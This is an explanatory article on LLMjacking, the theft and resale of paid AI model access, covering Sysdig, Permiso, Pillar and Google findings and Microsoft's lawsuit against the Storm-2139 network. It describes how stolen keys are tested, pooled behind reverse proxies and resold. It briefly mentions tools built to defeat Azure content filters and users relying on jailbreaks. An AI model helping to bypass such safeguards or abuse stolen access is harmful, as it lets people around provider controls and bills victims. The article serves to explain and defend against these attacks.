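# Storm-2139 and LLMjacking, the theft and resale of AI model access

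## What LLMjacking is and how it was first described

LLMjacking is the unauthorized use of someone else's access to AI models, at their expense. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker usually obtains a paying customer's credentials and uses them to send prompts. The best-known case is Storm-2139, Microsoft's name for an alleged network that used stolen keys to the Azure OpenAI service and resold the access. It is the best known because Microsoft sued over it in December 2024, making its account of the scheme public in court papers.

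### From key to bill

Most organizations that use a large model do not run it themselves. Their programs send requests over the internet to a model on a provider's machines. To use it, a customer needs an account and a way to pay. In 2023, according to Vice's *People Are Pirating GPT-4 By Scraping Exposed API Keys*, OpenAI customers registered a credit card and then received an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request to prove that it may use a paid service. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer AI models on their cloud platforms alongside servers and storage, so a cloud credential, meaning any secret that gives access to the cloud account, may also give access to the models.

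The request goes to an endpoint, the network address at which a model receives requests. According to Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, the service then validates the credential, finds the account it belongs to, and checks that account's permissions and limits. If these checks pass, the service sends the prompt to the model, returns the answer, and records the usage against the account.

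Providers measure usage in tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), the post that named the practice, gave Amazon's spring 2024 price for Anthropic's Claude 2 model as $0.008 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.024 per 1,000 output tokens. Its sample request, for a story about a young wizard, used 16 input tokens and 300 output tokens. That request cost about seven-tenths of a cent at those prices, so large bills come from volume.

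The service checks only the key, not who is using it. Anyone with a copy has whatever permissions the account has, and the charges go to the owner. Copying a key does not disable the original, so the owner's programs keep running and nothing looks wrong until somebody reads the usage figures. A second login step, such as entering a code from a phone, does not help much because unattended programs cannot complete it, so keys generally work without one. *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (Lakshmanan, The Hacker News, 2026) describes intruders who took over corporate users' accounts and then generated new access keys to get around that step.

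People were stealing and sharing access to AI models before the practice was called LLMjacking. In 2023, a member of a chat server for ChatGPT enthusiasts searched Replit, a collaborative coding site where projects are public by default, for OpenAI keys that programmers had left in their code. The person boasted of finding more than 1,000 working keys after checking only half the results. One key belonged to an account with a $150,000 usage limit, which the person invited others to use for free. Vice obtained a screenshot showing $1,039.37 of use that month. OpenAI said it scans large public code collections and revokes the keys it finds.

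### The attack of April 2024

In April 2024, Sysdig, a cloud security software company, saw the first attack that it called LLMjacking, and Brucato described it on 6 May. Sysdig explained in *What is LLMjacking?* (2026) that it wanted a single word that search engines would not confuse with "LLM attack" or "cloud jacking". The ending comes from the older terms cryptojacking (the theft of computing power) and proxyjacking (the theft of internet connections).

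The intruders got in through a server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a common framework for building websites. The flaw, CVE-2021-3129, dates to 2021, so the owner had had about three years to install a fix. The intruders took cloud credentials from the server, used them to enter the cloud account, and tried to run the Claude models available there.

Sysdig's researchers also found the tools behind the requests, including a script that tested stolen credentials against ten AI services: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure, ElevenLabs, MakerSuite, Mistral, OpenAI, OpenRouter and Google Vertex AI. The script sent just enough to determine what each credential could do and its quota, without running any real prompts. Where possible, it also checked whether the account logged prompts.

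The case for resale rests on a reverse proxy, a server that takes users' requests and forwards them to another service. The script's code referred to one, and traffic matching that software tried to use the models in the compromised account. Such a proxy lets one operator serve many people from a pool of stolen keys without showing them a key. Brucato wrote that the attackers intended to sell access to other criminals, but Sysdig reported no customer, price or payment, and Brucato allowed for a different motive, extracting training data from the models. Later evidence supports the resale explanation. By February 2026, an underground marketplace was selling such access through Telegram and Discord (Morin, 2026, *LLMjacking*).

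### Where $46,000 a day comes from

Brucato's post also contained the number that later accounts of LLMjacking repeated most, a possible cost to the victim of over $46,000 a day. The arithmetic is short. Amazon's initial quota let a customer process 500,000 tokens of Claude 2 a minute in each region, a region being a group of data centers with its own limits. Brucato took the midpoint of the input and output prices, $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, and multiplied:

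- 500,000 tokens a minute at $0.016 per 1,000 tokens comes to $8 a minute.
- $8 a minute for 24 hours comes to $11,520 a day in one region.
- Four regions at $11,520 each come to $46,080 a day.

To reach this figure, the intruder must fill the quota in all four regions every minute of the day without anyone noticing, and use equal amounts of input and output. The same formula would give $23,040 if every token were input and $69,120 if every token were output. Chat programs tend to resend the whole conversation with each new message, so input is the larger share and the figure would be lower.

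Brucato called this a worst-case scenario. The $46,080 figure is the most a thief could spend within the account's limits. Nobody had received a bill for that amount, and the calculation doesn't show what a typical theft costs. By October, however, Sysdig was describing the figure as a past cost, writing in its *2024 Global Threat Year-in-Review* (2024) that LLMjacking "originally cost victims up to $46,000 per day". When a thief uses up the quota, the owner's own requests also start to fail, which doesn't appear on any bill.

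### The follow-up of September 2024

On 18 September 2024, four months after its first post, Sysdig published *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*. It reported that requests had increased tenfold during July and that the number of network addresses taking part had doubled over the first half of the year.

The "tenfold" increase was uneven. Over several months, the team detected more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock, nearly nine-tenths of them in two bursts: 61,000 within three hours on 11 July and 15,000 on 24 July. On other days the count was in the hundreds. One or two busy operators could have produced the whole increase. The count of network addresses covered attacks on a single set of credentials.

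Sysdig's new cost estimate was over $100,000 a day. Sysdig did not publish the calculation this time, but it reasoned that a newer model such as Claude 3 Opus might cost two or three times as much as Claude 2, which would raise the old worst case to between $92,000 and $138,000 a day. The new estimate depends on every assumption behind the May figure.

Sysdig's October review came closer to a real cost, estimating that a three-hour burst of calls in July cost $24,000 to $30,000. The review counted 80,000 calls in that burst, whereas Sysdig had reported 61,000 in September, and it does not explain the difference. At the same price per call, 61,000 calls would have cost roughly $18,000 to $23,000. Either count is far more than one person could type in three hours. Sysdig estimated that a single user makes 500 to 1,000 calls a day, and presumed that the burst came from automation and shared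 or resold access.

About 95% of the captured prompts were role-play, in which a user converses with the model as if it were a character, and most of these conversations were sexual. The prompts were 80% English and 10% Korean. Some users had the model read images, and one asked for help getting a perfect score on a puzzle. Another had it write a script for using the stolen access more heavily. In the spring, the intruders used models that the victim had already switched on, but by September they were trying to switch on others.

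Part of the demand came from places where the models were not for sale. Amazon and Microsoft had restricted their services in Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. One captured prompt, in Russian, contained a student's final project, a chatbot that would tell students their timetables and grades. Names in the text led the researchers to place the student at a university in Russia. They believed the student's prompts went through a bot hosted abroad, which used the stolen credentials. Sysdig called the student an attacker, though if so, the student may not have known about the theft. This is a single well-documented case. The team saw many more prompts in Russian, but language alone does not establish where the users were.

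### What Sysdig could see

The prompts came from logs that Amazon Bedrock keeps only if the account holder turns logging on. Some intruders checked for logging first and avoided accounts that had it, and later intruders tried to turn it off. Sysdig could therefore read only the prompts of people who had not checked. People writing malicious software have more reason to check than people role-playing with a fictional character, so the 95% figure may well overstate the share of role-play in LLMjacking as a whole.

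The follow-up's request counts also came from one platform, though the script had tested credentials for ten services. Sysdig did not publish a count of victims or an invoice, and there may have been no invoice to publish. Brucato wrote of logging in "our setup", and the company's researchers use honeypots, decoy systems built to attract intruders, so at least some of the abused accounts were probably Sysdig's own.

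Sysdig also had a commercial interest in a large daily figure, because its posts recommend the kind of tools it sells. That is no reason to doubt the logs, and the May estimate is easy to check because Brucato showed the calculation, but the September estimate deserves less weight. Other security specialists quickly adopted the category. MITRE ATT&CK's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, dates from 25 September 2024 and now covers LLMjacking.

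### Cryptojacking, open endpoints and free accounts

Cryptojacking is a related crime in which an intruder mines cryptocurrency on the victim's computers, and the victim pays for the machines and the power. Both crimes often start with a stolen cloud credential, but they differ in how the cost builds up and how easily the owner can notice it. In a February 2024 attack, intruders tried to start 6,000 small cloud servers to earn a new cryptocurrency. Sysdig put the potential cost at $2,000 a day, or $22,000 if all the servers had public network addresses. Thousands of new servers are hard to miss, and mining shows up as heavy processor use. An LLMjacker doesn't start any servers, because the model is already running. Stolen requests look much like legitimate ones, so the defender has to judge them by their volume, where they come from and whether they fit the account's usual activity.

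The proceeds also differ, because a miner gets coins and needs no customers, while an LLMjacker gets a model's answers, which are worth something only to a person who wants them. This is why so much of the later history concerns resale.

Stolen keys are also a different problem from endpoints that owners leave open without a password. Many organizations run freely available models on their own machines with software such as Ollama, which requires no credential by default. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, cite a count of nearly 20,000 Ollama installations reachable from the internet. They set up four decoys and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses over 84 days in the summer of 2026. Most were automated programs checking what was there, though some visitors tried to take over the machine or exhaust its resources.

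Morin counts the abuse of open endpoints as LLMjacking, and it fits a definition based on unauthorized use at someone else's expense. In practice, though, it differs greatly from the use of stolen keys. No secret has leaked, so there is no key to revoke, and the owner has to close the endpoint or put a login in front of it. The owner usually loses electricity and hardware capacity rather than being billed per token. Free trial accounts are another case. Hou and colleagues studied 513 software projects that repackage free access to AI services for other uses, where the provider bears most of the cost.

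Investigators have since seen actual charges as large as the 2024 estimates. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports Google's finding that some incidents cost more than $100,000 in a single day, and that totals reached $1 million at some organizations before anyone cut off the access.

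## How stolen model access is resold

Running up a $1 million bill for model use takes automated programs or many people using the same stolen credentials, and resellers bring in those people. Someone finds a working credential, tests what it can access, adds it to a pool behind a reverse proxy and sells use of the pool. One group may do all of this, but Muncaster reports that Google has begun to see intruders obtain access and separate operators sell it, through services Google calls "LLM Mixers".

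### Finding and testing credentials

According to The Hacker News, intruders in the cases Google investigated in 2026 most often got in with exposed or stolen cloud credentials. Some took keys from public code on GitHub. A group that Google calls UNC6993 set up a fake application portal that asked visitors to paste in an active access token, which let the group in without a password or a second login step.

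Thieves can also collect keys in bulk. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes poisoned software packages that copy the credentials on a programmer's machine and then infect the software that programmer releases next. A breach at a company that hosts other people's AI projects can expose many customers' keys at once. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine such platforms that disclosed security incidents in October 2026, and added three more by 3 November. They wrote that the attacks were leading to LLMjacking at scale, though their count does not measure how many keys reached resellers.

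Thieves still test credentials before using them, as the intruders of April 2024 did. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) explains that a request for a single token of output is enough and causes no visible jump in activity. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several of Google's cases the intruders switched on AI services that the victim had never activated. A company that uses no AI can therefore receive a large AI bill.

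### What the reverse proxy does for the seller

A reverse proxy lets a seller resell stolen access without giving buyers the key. Handing each buyer a key would be simpler, but the seller would soon lose control of it, because a buyer could copy it, pass it on or use up its quota. When the owner revoked the key, everyone who had paid would want a new one.

The seller issues the buyer a credential that works only at the proxy. When a request comes in, the proxy checks that the buyer has paid, picks a stolen key that can reach the requested model, and forwards the request with that key. It then returns the answer and records the use against the buyer's account.

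The buyer may not know that the proxy uses a stolen key. The provider sees the proxy's network address instead of the buyer's, so it cannot tell which country the buyer is in or ban a buyer who breaks its rules. If a key stops working, the proxy switches to another, and the buyer may not notice. Revoking the key ends the victim's charges, but the seller loses only one key from the pool.

Reselling stolen access requires little original programming. Unit 42 found that many resale services run on a few open-source programs, including new-api and one-api, which handle billing, key rotation and model selection. These programs also have lawful uses, such as sharing a company's own paid access among its staff, so finding one on a network is a reason to check whose keys it holds.

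### A key exposed on purpose

The closest view of a resale service at work comes from an experiment in 2024. Permiso, a cloud security company, had seen intruders abuse Amazon Bedrock in several clients' accounts, but none of the clients had logged the prompts. It therefore set up a decoy account with logging switched on, and on 25 June it put a working key in a file on GitHub. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* gives the timeline:

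- Within minutes, strangers were trying to use the key on Bedrock.
- Over the next six weeks, attempts came from twelve different networks.
- On 5 August, one user's requests rose sharply. Permiso logged more than 75,000 successful calls over two days, almost all from a single address in Moldova.
- On 6 August, Amazon restricted the account's use of Bedrock, about 35 hours after the calls had climbed into the thousands and 42 days after the first misuse.

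Almost all the prompts were sexual role-play, and a small share involved child sexual abuse. Many used jailbreaks, instructions meant to get a model to ignore its restrictions. If one person makes 500 to 1,000 calls a day, as Sysdig had estimated, this traffic would come from roughly 40 to 75 people. That many people behind one address would be consistent with a chat service running on stolen access.

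The journalist Brian Krebs reported on his site, Krebs on Security (2024), that the experiment cost Permiso $3,500, or less than five cents a call. He also wrote that the chat service picked up the key within minutes. In Permiso's timeline, the first attempts came within minutes, but the heavy chat traffic came six weeks later. Somebody may have held or traded the key in between.

Ian Ahl of Permiso told Krebs that the host of such a service charges subscribers while someone else pays for their prompts. Permiso captured the prompts but no payments, and it could not identify the service. When its researchers looked up character names from the prompts, they found almost all of them on Chub, a role-play site. Chub replied that its models run on its own infrastructure and that it does not take part in illegal activity. Chub's users share characters, so another service could easily have copied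 the names.

Amazon responded that its systems had worked as designed and that the researchers had chosen not to act on its warnings. It had warned Permiso on the first day. On 1 August it also quarantined the key, which applied a set of automatic restrictions for exposed keys, but the quarantine did not cover Bedrock at the time. Amazon added Bedrock shortly before Krebs published the story in October.

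### Proxies and storefronts

By early 2025 Sysdig had found more than a dozen proxy servers running on stolen credentials for OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and other services. This count covers only the servers that one team found, so it is a poor guide to the size of the trade. The operators added new models quickly. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* describes a proxy that offered DeepSeek-V3, a model from a Chinese AI company, a few days after its release on 26 December 2024. Information Security Buzz (2025) reported a similar pattern after the release of DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January.

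A year later Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, described an open storefront. The company had set up decoy servers that looked like carelessly configured AI systems. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions on them between December 2025 and January 2026. It gives an average of 972 sessions a day over 40 days, but 35,000 sessions over 40 days would average 875. The discrepancy is small and does not affect the argument.

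Several groups produced the 35,000 sessions, and by late January 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against MCP servers, which connect models to files, databases and other tools. Pillar found no confirmed link between that campaign and the storefront. The total therefore measures interest in exposed AI systems, and only some of it comes from the resale business.

The activity tied to a storefront called "The Unified LLM API Gateway" shows a supply chain. Public search services scan for machines that are reachable from the internet and list them. Two to eight hours after a scan, on average, servers tied to the storefront tested the endpoints to see which models they offered and how well they answered. The storefront sold discounted access to more than 30 AI providers, and buyers could pay in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

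The attackers mainly targeted endpoints that their owners had left open, rather than accounts with stolen keys. An open server can supply whatever model its owner runs there, and an unprotected company chatbot may pass requests on to a paid model. These two sources don't fully explain how one shop could offer 30 providers, so the decoys don't show where much of its stock came from. Pillar traced the operation to a person using the name "Hecker", partly because the shop's administration page displayed that name. Pillar's account includes no reply from the operator and no test purchase.

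Pillar called this the first LLMjacking marketplace with complete attribution, although Microsoft had sued the alleged Storm-2139 network a year earlier. Morin described the same marketplace for Sysdig in February 2026, but that account relayed Pillar's findings and is not independent evidence.

### Jet Night and the bill of nearly $1 million

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) provides better evidence of what resale costs a victim. One service it names, Jet Night, advertised unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. Google also describes more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and a victim left with nearly $1 million in charges.

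Press accounts differ in how they connect these facts. Sugue links the $60 plan to the bill of nearly $1 million without naming the service, and mentions the calls separately as "one case". Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, attributes both the calls and the bill to Jet Night, and Antipov also connects them. So the calls and the bill belong to the same case, but it is less certain that the whole bill built up in those eight hours. Google's headline figure for a single day was "exceeding $100,000", which would be oddly low if one victim had lost nearly $1 million within a day.

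Other victims have reported losses on a similar scale. In 2026 attackers used a stolen key belonging to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for three weeks and consumed $600,000 in credits (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*). That averages about $29,000 a day. Unit 42 describes a case in which attackers put exposed credentials into a resale service within minutes, leading to nearly $1 million in charges. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) also mentions a bill of nearly $1 million, as well as a software architect's bill for $25,000. None of the three million-dollar accounts names the victim, so they may describe the same incident.

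These figures also cover only losses that somebody thought worth reporting. As Duggan points out, Google did not say how many incidents or victims there were or give a total loss, so its figures cannot serve as averages. Companies that call in Mandiant, Google's incident response business, have probably suffered more than most.

### Why a seller can charge $60

$1 million divided by 500,000 calls is $2 a call. The true figure is probably lower, because the bill was a little under $1 million, there were more than 500,000 calls, and the bill may have included other calls. Even so, $2 is over 40 times the cost of each call in Permiso's experiment. Newer models often cost more per token, and a program working through a large body of code may send far more text with each request than a person in a chat.

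At $2 a call, a subscriber's $60 fee would cover 30 calls. A reseller that paid the provider's prices would lose money on every call after that. To cover a bill of nearly $1 million, it would need some 16,000 subscribers, each paying for a month.

Jet Night owed the provider nothing, because the charges went to the victim. Such a seller still has to obtain keys, run servers and deal with customers, but each extra request adds almost nothing to those costs. The price only has to cover them and be low enough to attract buyers. The low cost of each request also helps explain the offer of unlimited use. The seller has no reason to limit how much subscribers use a key, since its owner may revoke it at any time and make the remaining quota worthless to the seller.

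Sellers are limited mainly by their supply of working keys. According to Duggan, Jet Night posted outage notices on Telegram. The outages may have been caused by failing keys, though ordinary faults could also explain them. Some operators try to keep each compromised account usable for longer. Sugue describes an attacker who created and deleted short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud to avoid controls, while checking the billing page to see the victim's charges.

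Duggan estimates that comparable legitimate plans cost $100 to $250 a month, which makes Jet Night 40% to 76% cheaper. Okta, which sells login security, reports that discounts sometimes reach 70% to 90% off standard subscription prices. A low price does not prove theft, since some resellers exploit free trials instead. Google believes Jet Night depends on stolen keys to make a profit. The pricing supports this, since a reseller paying $2 per call could not afford to sell unlimited calls for $60 a month.

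### Who buys

Many buyers are developers who want cheaper access to the best models, according to Unit 42. They find proxy services, known in the trade as "transfer stations", through advertisements on Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao, and pay with credits that the seller issues. But the operator can read everything that passes through the proxy, including private code, and can secretly send requests to a worse model than the one the buyer paid for.

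Other customers cannot buy from the provider at any price. Sysdig listed people in sanctioned countries, such as the student in Russia, and people whom a provider had banned. The proxy gets both groups past the provider's checks because the provider sees the victim's account. Unit 42 adds that states could use transfer stations to train their own models on the outputs of leading models.

People who want forbidden content have a similar motive. A proxy protects them from losing their own accounts, since any suspension falls on the victim. The users in Permiso's experiment still needed jailbreaks, because a proxy does not remove the restrictions built into a model.

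Some stolen access also goes into automated hacking. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums. Morin describes intruders who used AI to gain administrator rights in a victim's cloud within minutes, then turned to LLMjacking.

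## How Microsoft took Storm-2139 to court

Storm-2139's alleged customers wanted images that Microsoft's rules forbid, especially sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Nearly everything publicly known about the group comes from Microsoft, the plaintiff. Its claims about who did what are allegations, because no reported trial has tested its evidence.

### From a stolen key to a sealed complaint

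In a feature published on 8 May 2025, Microsoft described how it discovered the misuse. On a Friday afternoon in July 2024, Phillip Misner, the head of its AI incident response team, learned that somebody was using a customer's stolen API key to make sexualized images of celebrities. Misner's team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, and the team expanded the response to the whole company. The Friday was probably 26 July, because Microsoft's court papers allege fraud starting on that date.

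Investigators traced many of the images through Content Credentials, a label that Microsoft's service adds to image files to record where they came from. They concluded that the keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft canceled and replaced those customers' credentials, which it says kept the misuse from continuing past September.

Microsoft has given two accounts of how the thieves got the keys. Its blog post of 27 February 2025, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, says that the group used exposed credentials "scraped from public sources". Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), submitted to the court the same day, says that exactly how the defendants had obtained all the keys was unknown, and alleges that at least one defendant had been active on a site that trades data from breaches.

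Both accounts can be true if the thieves scraped some keys and got others elsewhere. The difference matters to customers because a search of public code can find a key left there, but not one stolen from a private system.

On 19 December 2024 Microsoft filed case 1:24-cv-02323 in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia. The judge is Michael Nachmanoff, according to the case page *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) from the legal news service Law360. Microsoft sued ten "John Does", the placeholder name US courts accept for defendants a plaintiff cannot yet identify. It accused three of running the service and seven of using it.

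Microsoft filed this first complaint under seal, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. Sealing keeps a filing out of public view, so the defendants had no warning to move their website or delete its contents. The court issued a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order, and a preliminary injunction, which can last while a case is pending. Microsoft used these orders to seize a website it called instrumental to the operation. The court unsealed the papers on 10 January 2025.

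### Why sue people without names

Three days later, in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) called the suit a positive move but was not sure it would "matter in the end". A reader of his blog called a suit against ten unidentified people "performance art".

The reader's point holds for a lawsuit meant to make a particular person pay, but the Digital Crimes Unit (DCU), the team of lawyers and investigators that brings Microsoft's civil cases against cybercrime, wanted other things first. A company can't arrest anyone or search a home, but if it sues, a judge can order other companies to act, such as the one that manages a web address. Those companies will generally comply even if the defendants never appear.

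A seized website is also a source of evidence. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, posted on the day of the unsealing, DCU lawyer Masada expected the site to show who was behind the service and how it made money, and to lead to more of the group's infrastructure. A lawsuit also lets the plaintiff use discovery, the process for demanding records and other evidence. Microsoft credits "investigation and discovery" with identifying people it had first sued as John Does.

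On 27 February 2025, ten weeks after filing, Microsoft asked to replace four of the placeholders with names. According to its Digital Defense Report for 2025, Microsoft made criminal referrals in March to the US Department of Justice, the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency and Europol's cybercrime center. A referral gives an agency evidence and a request to investigate, but the agency decides whether to do so.

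The DCU has used this approach for years. In a June 2026 case against the operators of two malicious programs, Microsoft published a notice to five unnamed defendants, warning that the court could rule against them by default if they did not respond. A public notice can reach defendants whose names and addresses are unknown.

### The alleged members

Microsoft divides Storm-2139 into creators, who wrote the tools, providers, who adapted them and supplied them to others, and users, who made the images. It says providers often offered different tiers of service and payment. The amended complaint contains these allegations about individuals:

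| Person | Apparent location | Alleged part |
|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia ("Fiz") | Iran | Controlled the image program's code and download page, and held stolen Azure keys |
| Ricky Yuen ("cg-dot") | Hong Kong | Kept a version of the proxy built for Google's cloud |
| Alan Krysiak ("Drago") | United Kingdom | Had proxy addresses, stolen credentials and a version of the proxy for Azure and other services |
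| Phát Phùng Tấn ("Asakuri") | Vietnam | Controlled proxy addresses, stolen credentials and a version of the proxy for Azure and other services |
| Unnamed ("Sekrit") | Austria | Was associated with a website in the proxy network |
| Unnamed | Illinois | Had access to the proxy tool |
| Four unnamed users | Not stated | Made prohibited images, including intimate images of celebrities |
| Three unnamed users | Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark | Got into the service but did not appear to make prohibited images |

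Microsoft dropped its claims against the person in Illinois, but kept the right to sue again, so that the civil case would not interfere with a possible criminal case. It also withheld the name of a person it had identified in Florida. Masada had described the group as foreign-based in January, but the investigation changed Microsoft's view within weeks.

Microsoft's descriptions are not always consistent. The February blog post calls all four named people primary developers, but its diagram lists three of them, including Fiz, as providers. The May 2025 feature puts the number of users in the complaint at ten, while the amended complaint lists seven. The labels are best read as a rough guide to who did what.

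### The image program and the proxy

Microsoft alleges that the group's service consisted of two pieces of software. The first, de3u, ran on the user's own computer and provided a simple form for requesting pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, through Azure. This let people who could not program use a stolen key.

The second tool was a reverse proxy between de3u and Azure. Microsoft alleges that it also saved the finished images on an Amazon server in Virginia. Both tools were built to get around the content filters that block forbidden prompts and images.

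According to Microsoft, the proxy also worked with services other than Azure. Yuen's version worked with what appeared to be stolen Google credentials, and the versions attributed to Krysiak and Tấn could reach several other companies' models. Replacing Azure keys would not have cut off access to those services.

Microsoft alleges that the providers sold access. However, its amended complaint contains no price, sales total or count of paying customers, so it is stronger evidence of misuse than of the size of the business.

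### Seven claims

Microsoft makes five claims under federal law and two under the law of Virginia:

- **Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.** The defendants used Microsoft's computers without permission and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.
- **Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), circumvention.** They got past technical locks that protect copyrighted software.
- **DMCA, trafficking.** They supplied other people with tools for getting past those locks.
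- **Lanham Act.** They made or distributed harmful images whose files carried Microsoft's trademark, which could mislead people about the source and damage the brand.
- **Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO).** They worked together as an enterprise that repeatedly committed fraud.
- **Trespass to chattels.** They interfered with property belonging to someone else, in this case computers.
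- **Tortious interference.** They disrupted Microsoft's contracts with its customers by spending those customers' money.

The claims vary by defendant. Microsoft names Yuen only in the trafficking and RICO claims, which fits the allegation that Yuen's version of the proxy was made for Google's service. The three users who did not appear to make prohibited images face neither the RICO claim nor the trademark claim.

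The copyright claims concern the software that runs Azure, though the defendants wanted pictures and had no use for its source code. Microsoft argues that this software is copyrighted and that the check on a customer's key controls access to it. A defendant could reply that using a genuine key, even a stolen one, doesn't bypass that check. Microsoft can partly answer this because it also alleges that the defendants altered other details in their requests and defeated the content filters.

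The trademark claim depends on the Content Credentials label that helped investigators trace the images. The claim applies only to images that still had the label, and Microsoft alleges that the group's software could remove it.

RICO lets Microsoft treat tool makers, sellers and some users as parts of one scheme and seek three times its losses. The DCU used the law again in June 2026 against two separately developed malicious programs that shared infrastructure.

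### What the copyright claims could be worth

Under each DMCA claim, Microsoft could ask for a fixed sum per act as an alternative to proving what it lost. The range is $200 to $2,500, and Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts under each claim:

- 2,500 acts at $200 each come to $500,000.
- 2,500 acts at $2,500 each come to $6.25 million.

If a court awarded both claims in full, the total would be between $1 million and $12.5 million. Microsoft does not explain how it arrived at 2,500 acts, though it also alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images.

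These amounts are possible penalties, and the $5,000 in the computer fraud claim is only the minimum loss needed to bring that claim, so none of these figures measures how much model use the group stole. Microsoft has not published what the affected customers were charged. Any damages would go to Microsoft, although it alleges that the defendants drained its customers' accounts.

### Foreign defendants in a Virginia court

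Before a US court can rule against a person abroad, the plaintiff has to show that the person has sufficient ties to the place where the court sits. Having an American victim is not enough. To show these ties, Microsoft pointed to computers and companies in Virginia.

People downloaded de3u from a page with a .org address, and part of the proxy network used a .net address. The Public Interest Registry manages .org and Verisign manages .net, both from Reston, Virginia. Microsoft argued that the defendants had therefore chosen to rely on Virginia companies whenever someone used those addresses. It also said they had set up the proxy to copy images to the Amazon server in Virginia.

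The server is a stronger argument for jurisdiction than the .org and .net addresses. Millions of people use such addresses without thinking of Virginia, and if an address alone were enough, the court could hear a case against almost any of them. Saving thousands of images on a machine in the state is a closer connection, although someone renting a cloud server may not give much thought to where it is.

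Microsoft also had a fallback under a federal rule that lets a court count a foreign defendant's ties to the whole United States when the defendant doesn't have enough ties to any single state. The ties Microsoft listed were the group's use of Microsoft's Azure servers, Amazon, and Cloudflare, a US company whose network carried the proxy's traffic.

Virginia also has a practical advantage. The court has authority over a registry in the state, so a judge can order it to hand over a web address even if the owner is in Iran or Vietnam. Collecting millions of dollars from that owner would be much harder.

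### What the seizure changed

Most of Microsoft's published evidence of success concerns how people reacted. After the court papers were unsealed on 10 January, members of the channels Microsoft was monitoring speculated about who the John Does were. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to the lawyers to blame someone else. One accused "drago" on 11 January, and another described a proxy with more than 3,500 users.

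Maurice Mason, a DCU investigator, said that members "started giving up information on each other". This supports the claim that the suit helped Microsoft identify people, but anonymous accusers may have been protecting themselves or acting on grudges. Microsoft does not explain in the amended complaint how it matched each alias to a name, so outsiders cannot tell how much the identifications depend on such tips.

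Microsoft's claim about money is harder to assess. In *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline of DCU cases that runs to June 2026, the company wrote that it had "severed the group's revenue streams", but it gave no revenue figure from before or after the seizure. The timeline does include a figure for an earlier case against a seller of fraudulent Microsoft accounts, a drop of about 60% in fraudulent sign-ups.

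Microsoft has also described what it seized in different ways. The 2025 Digital Defense Report describes the main domain that members used "to communicate and collaborate", while the later timeline refers to "domains" that the group used to sell access. Losing a domain used for communication would disrupt a group, but it would not necessarily stop payments.

Microsoft replaced the stolen keys about three months before the lawsuit, so that step, rather than the seizure, protected those customers. Its lawyers alleged that the defendants kept sending communications to further the fraud until at least January 2025. The seizure may have ended whatever activity remained, but the lawyers warned that the group would probably resume if it got more keys.

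### No known judgment or arrest

Public sources show no judgment, arrest or criminal charge in the Storm-2139 case as of early December 2026. The full docket is in the federal courts' paid records system and may contain orders that nobody has reported.

It is unclear from public copies whether the court accepted the amended complaint. The available version is marked "proposed" and shows signs of being a draft, including a signature date one year too early. Law360's title for the case refers to "Does 4-10", as the amended complaint does, which suggests but does not prove that the court accepted the amendment.

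If the defendants never respond, the case could end in a default judgment, in which the plaintiff wins because nobody contests the claims. In an earlier suit by Microsoft against two John Does in the same court, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted the company a default judgment and a permanent injunction after nobody objected. A similar order here would strengthen Microsoft's control over the seized infrastructure, but the court would not hear the defendants' side.

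Criminal cases have followed some of the DCU's other suits. Nigerian police made arrests linked to RaccoonO365, a service for stealing passwords, in December 2025, three months after Microsoft seized its domains. In February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of another such group to two to three years in prison, 15 months after a seizure. No Storm-2139 arrests are known 23 months after the unsealing. Charges may still come, because investigations can stay secret for a long time and Microsoft withheld two American names to protect possible investigations.

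The suit did not stop the wider trade. The storefront that Pillar Security found was operating a year after the seizure, and Google was describing Jet Night in November 2026. Microsoft's own Digital Defense Report for 2026 lists the theft of AI serving capacity among current threats. The case may have deterred some would-be resellers, but nobody has published a way to count them. The DCU's stated aim is more modest than ending the trade. On the unit's website, Microsoft describes disruption as "often continuous, not one-and-done" and says it aims to make criminals rebuild at greater risk and expense.

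## How to protect AI keys and respond to a theft

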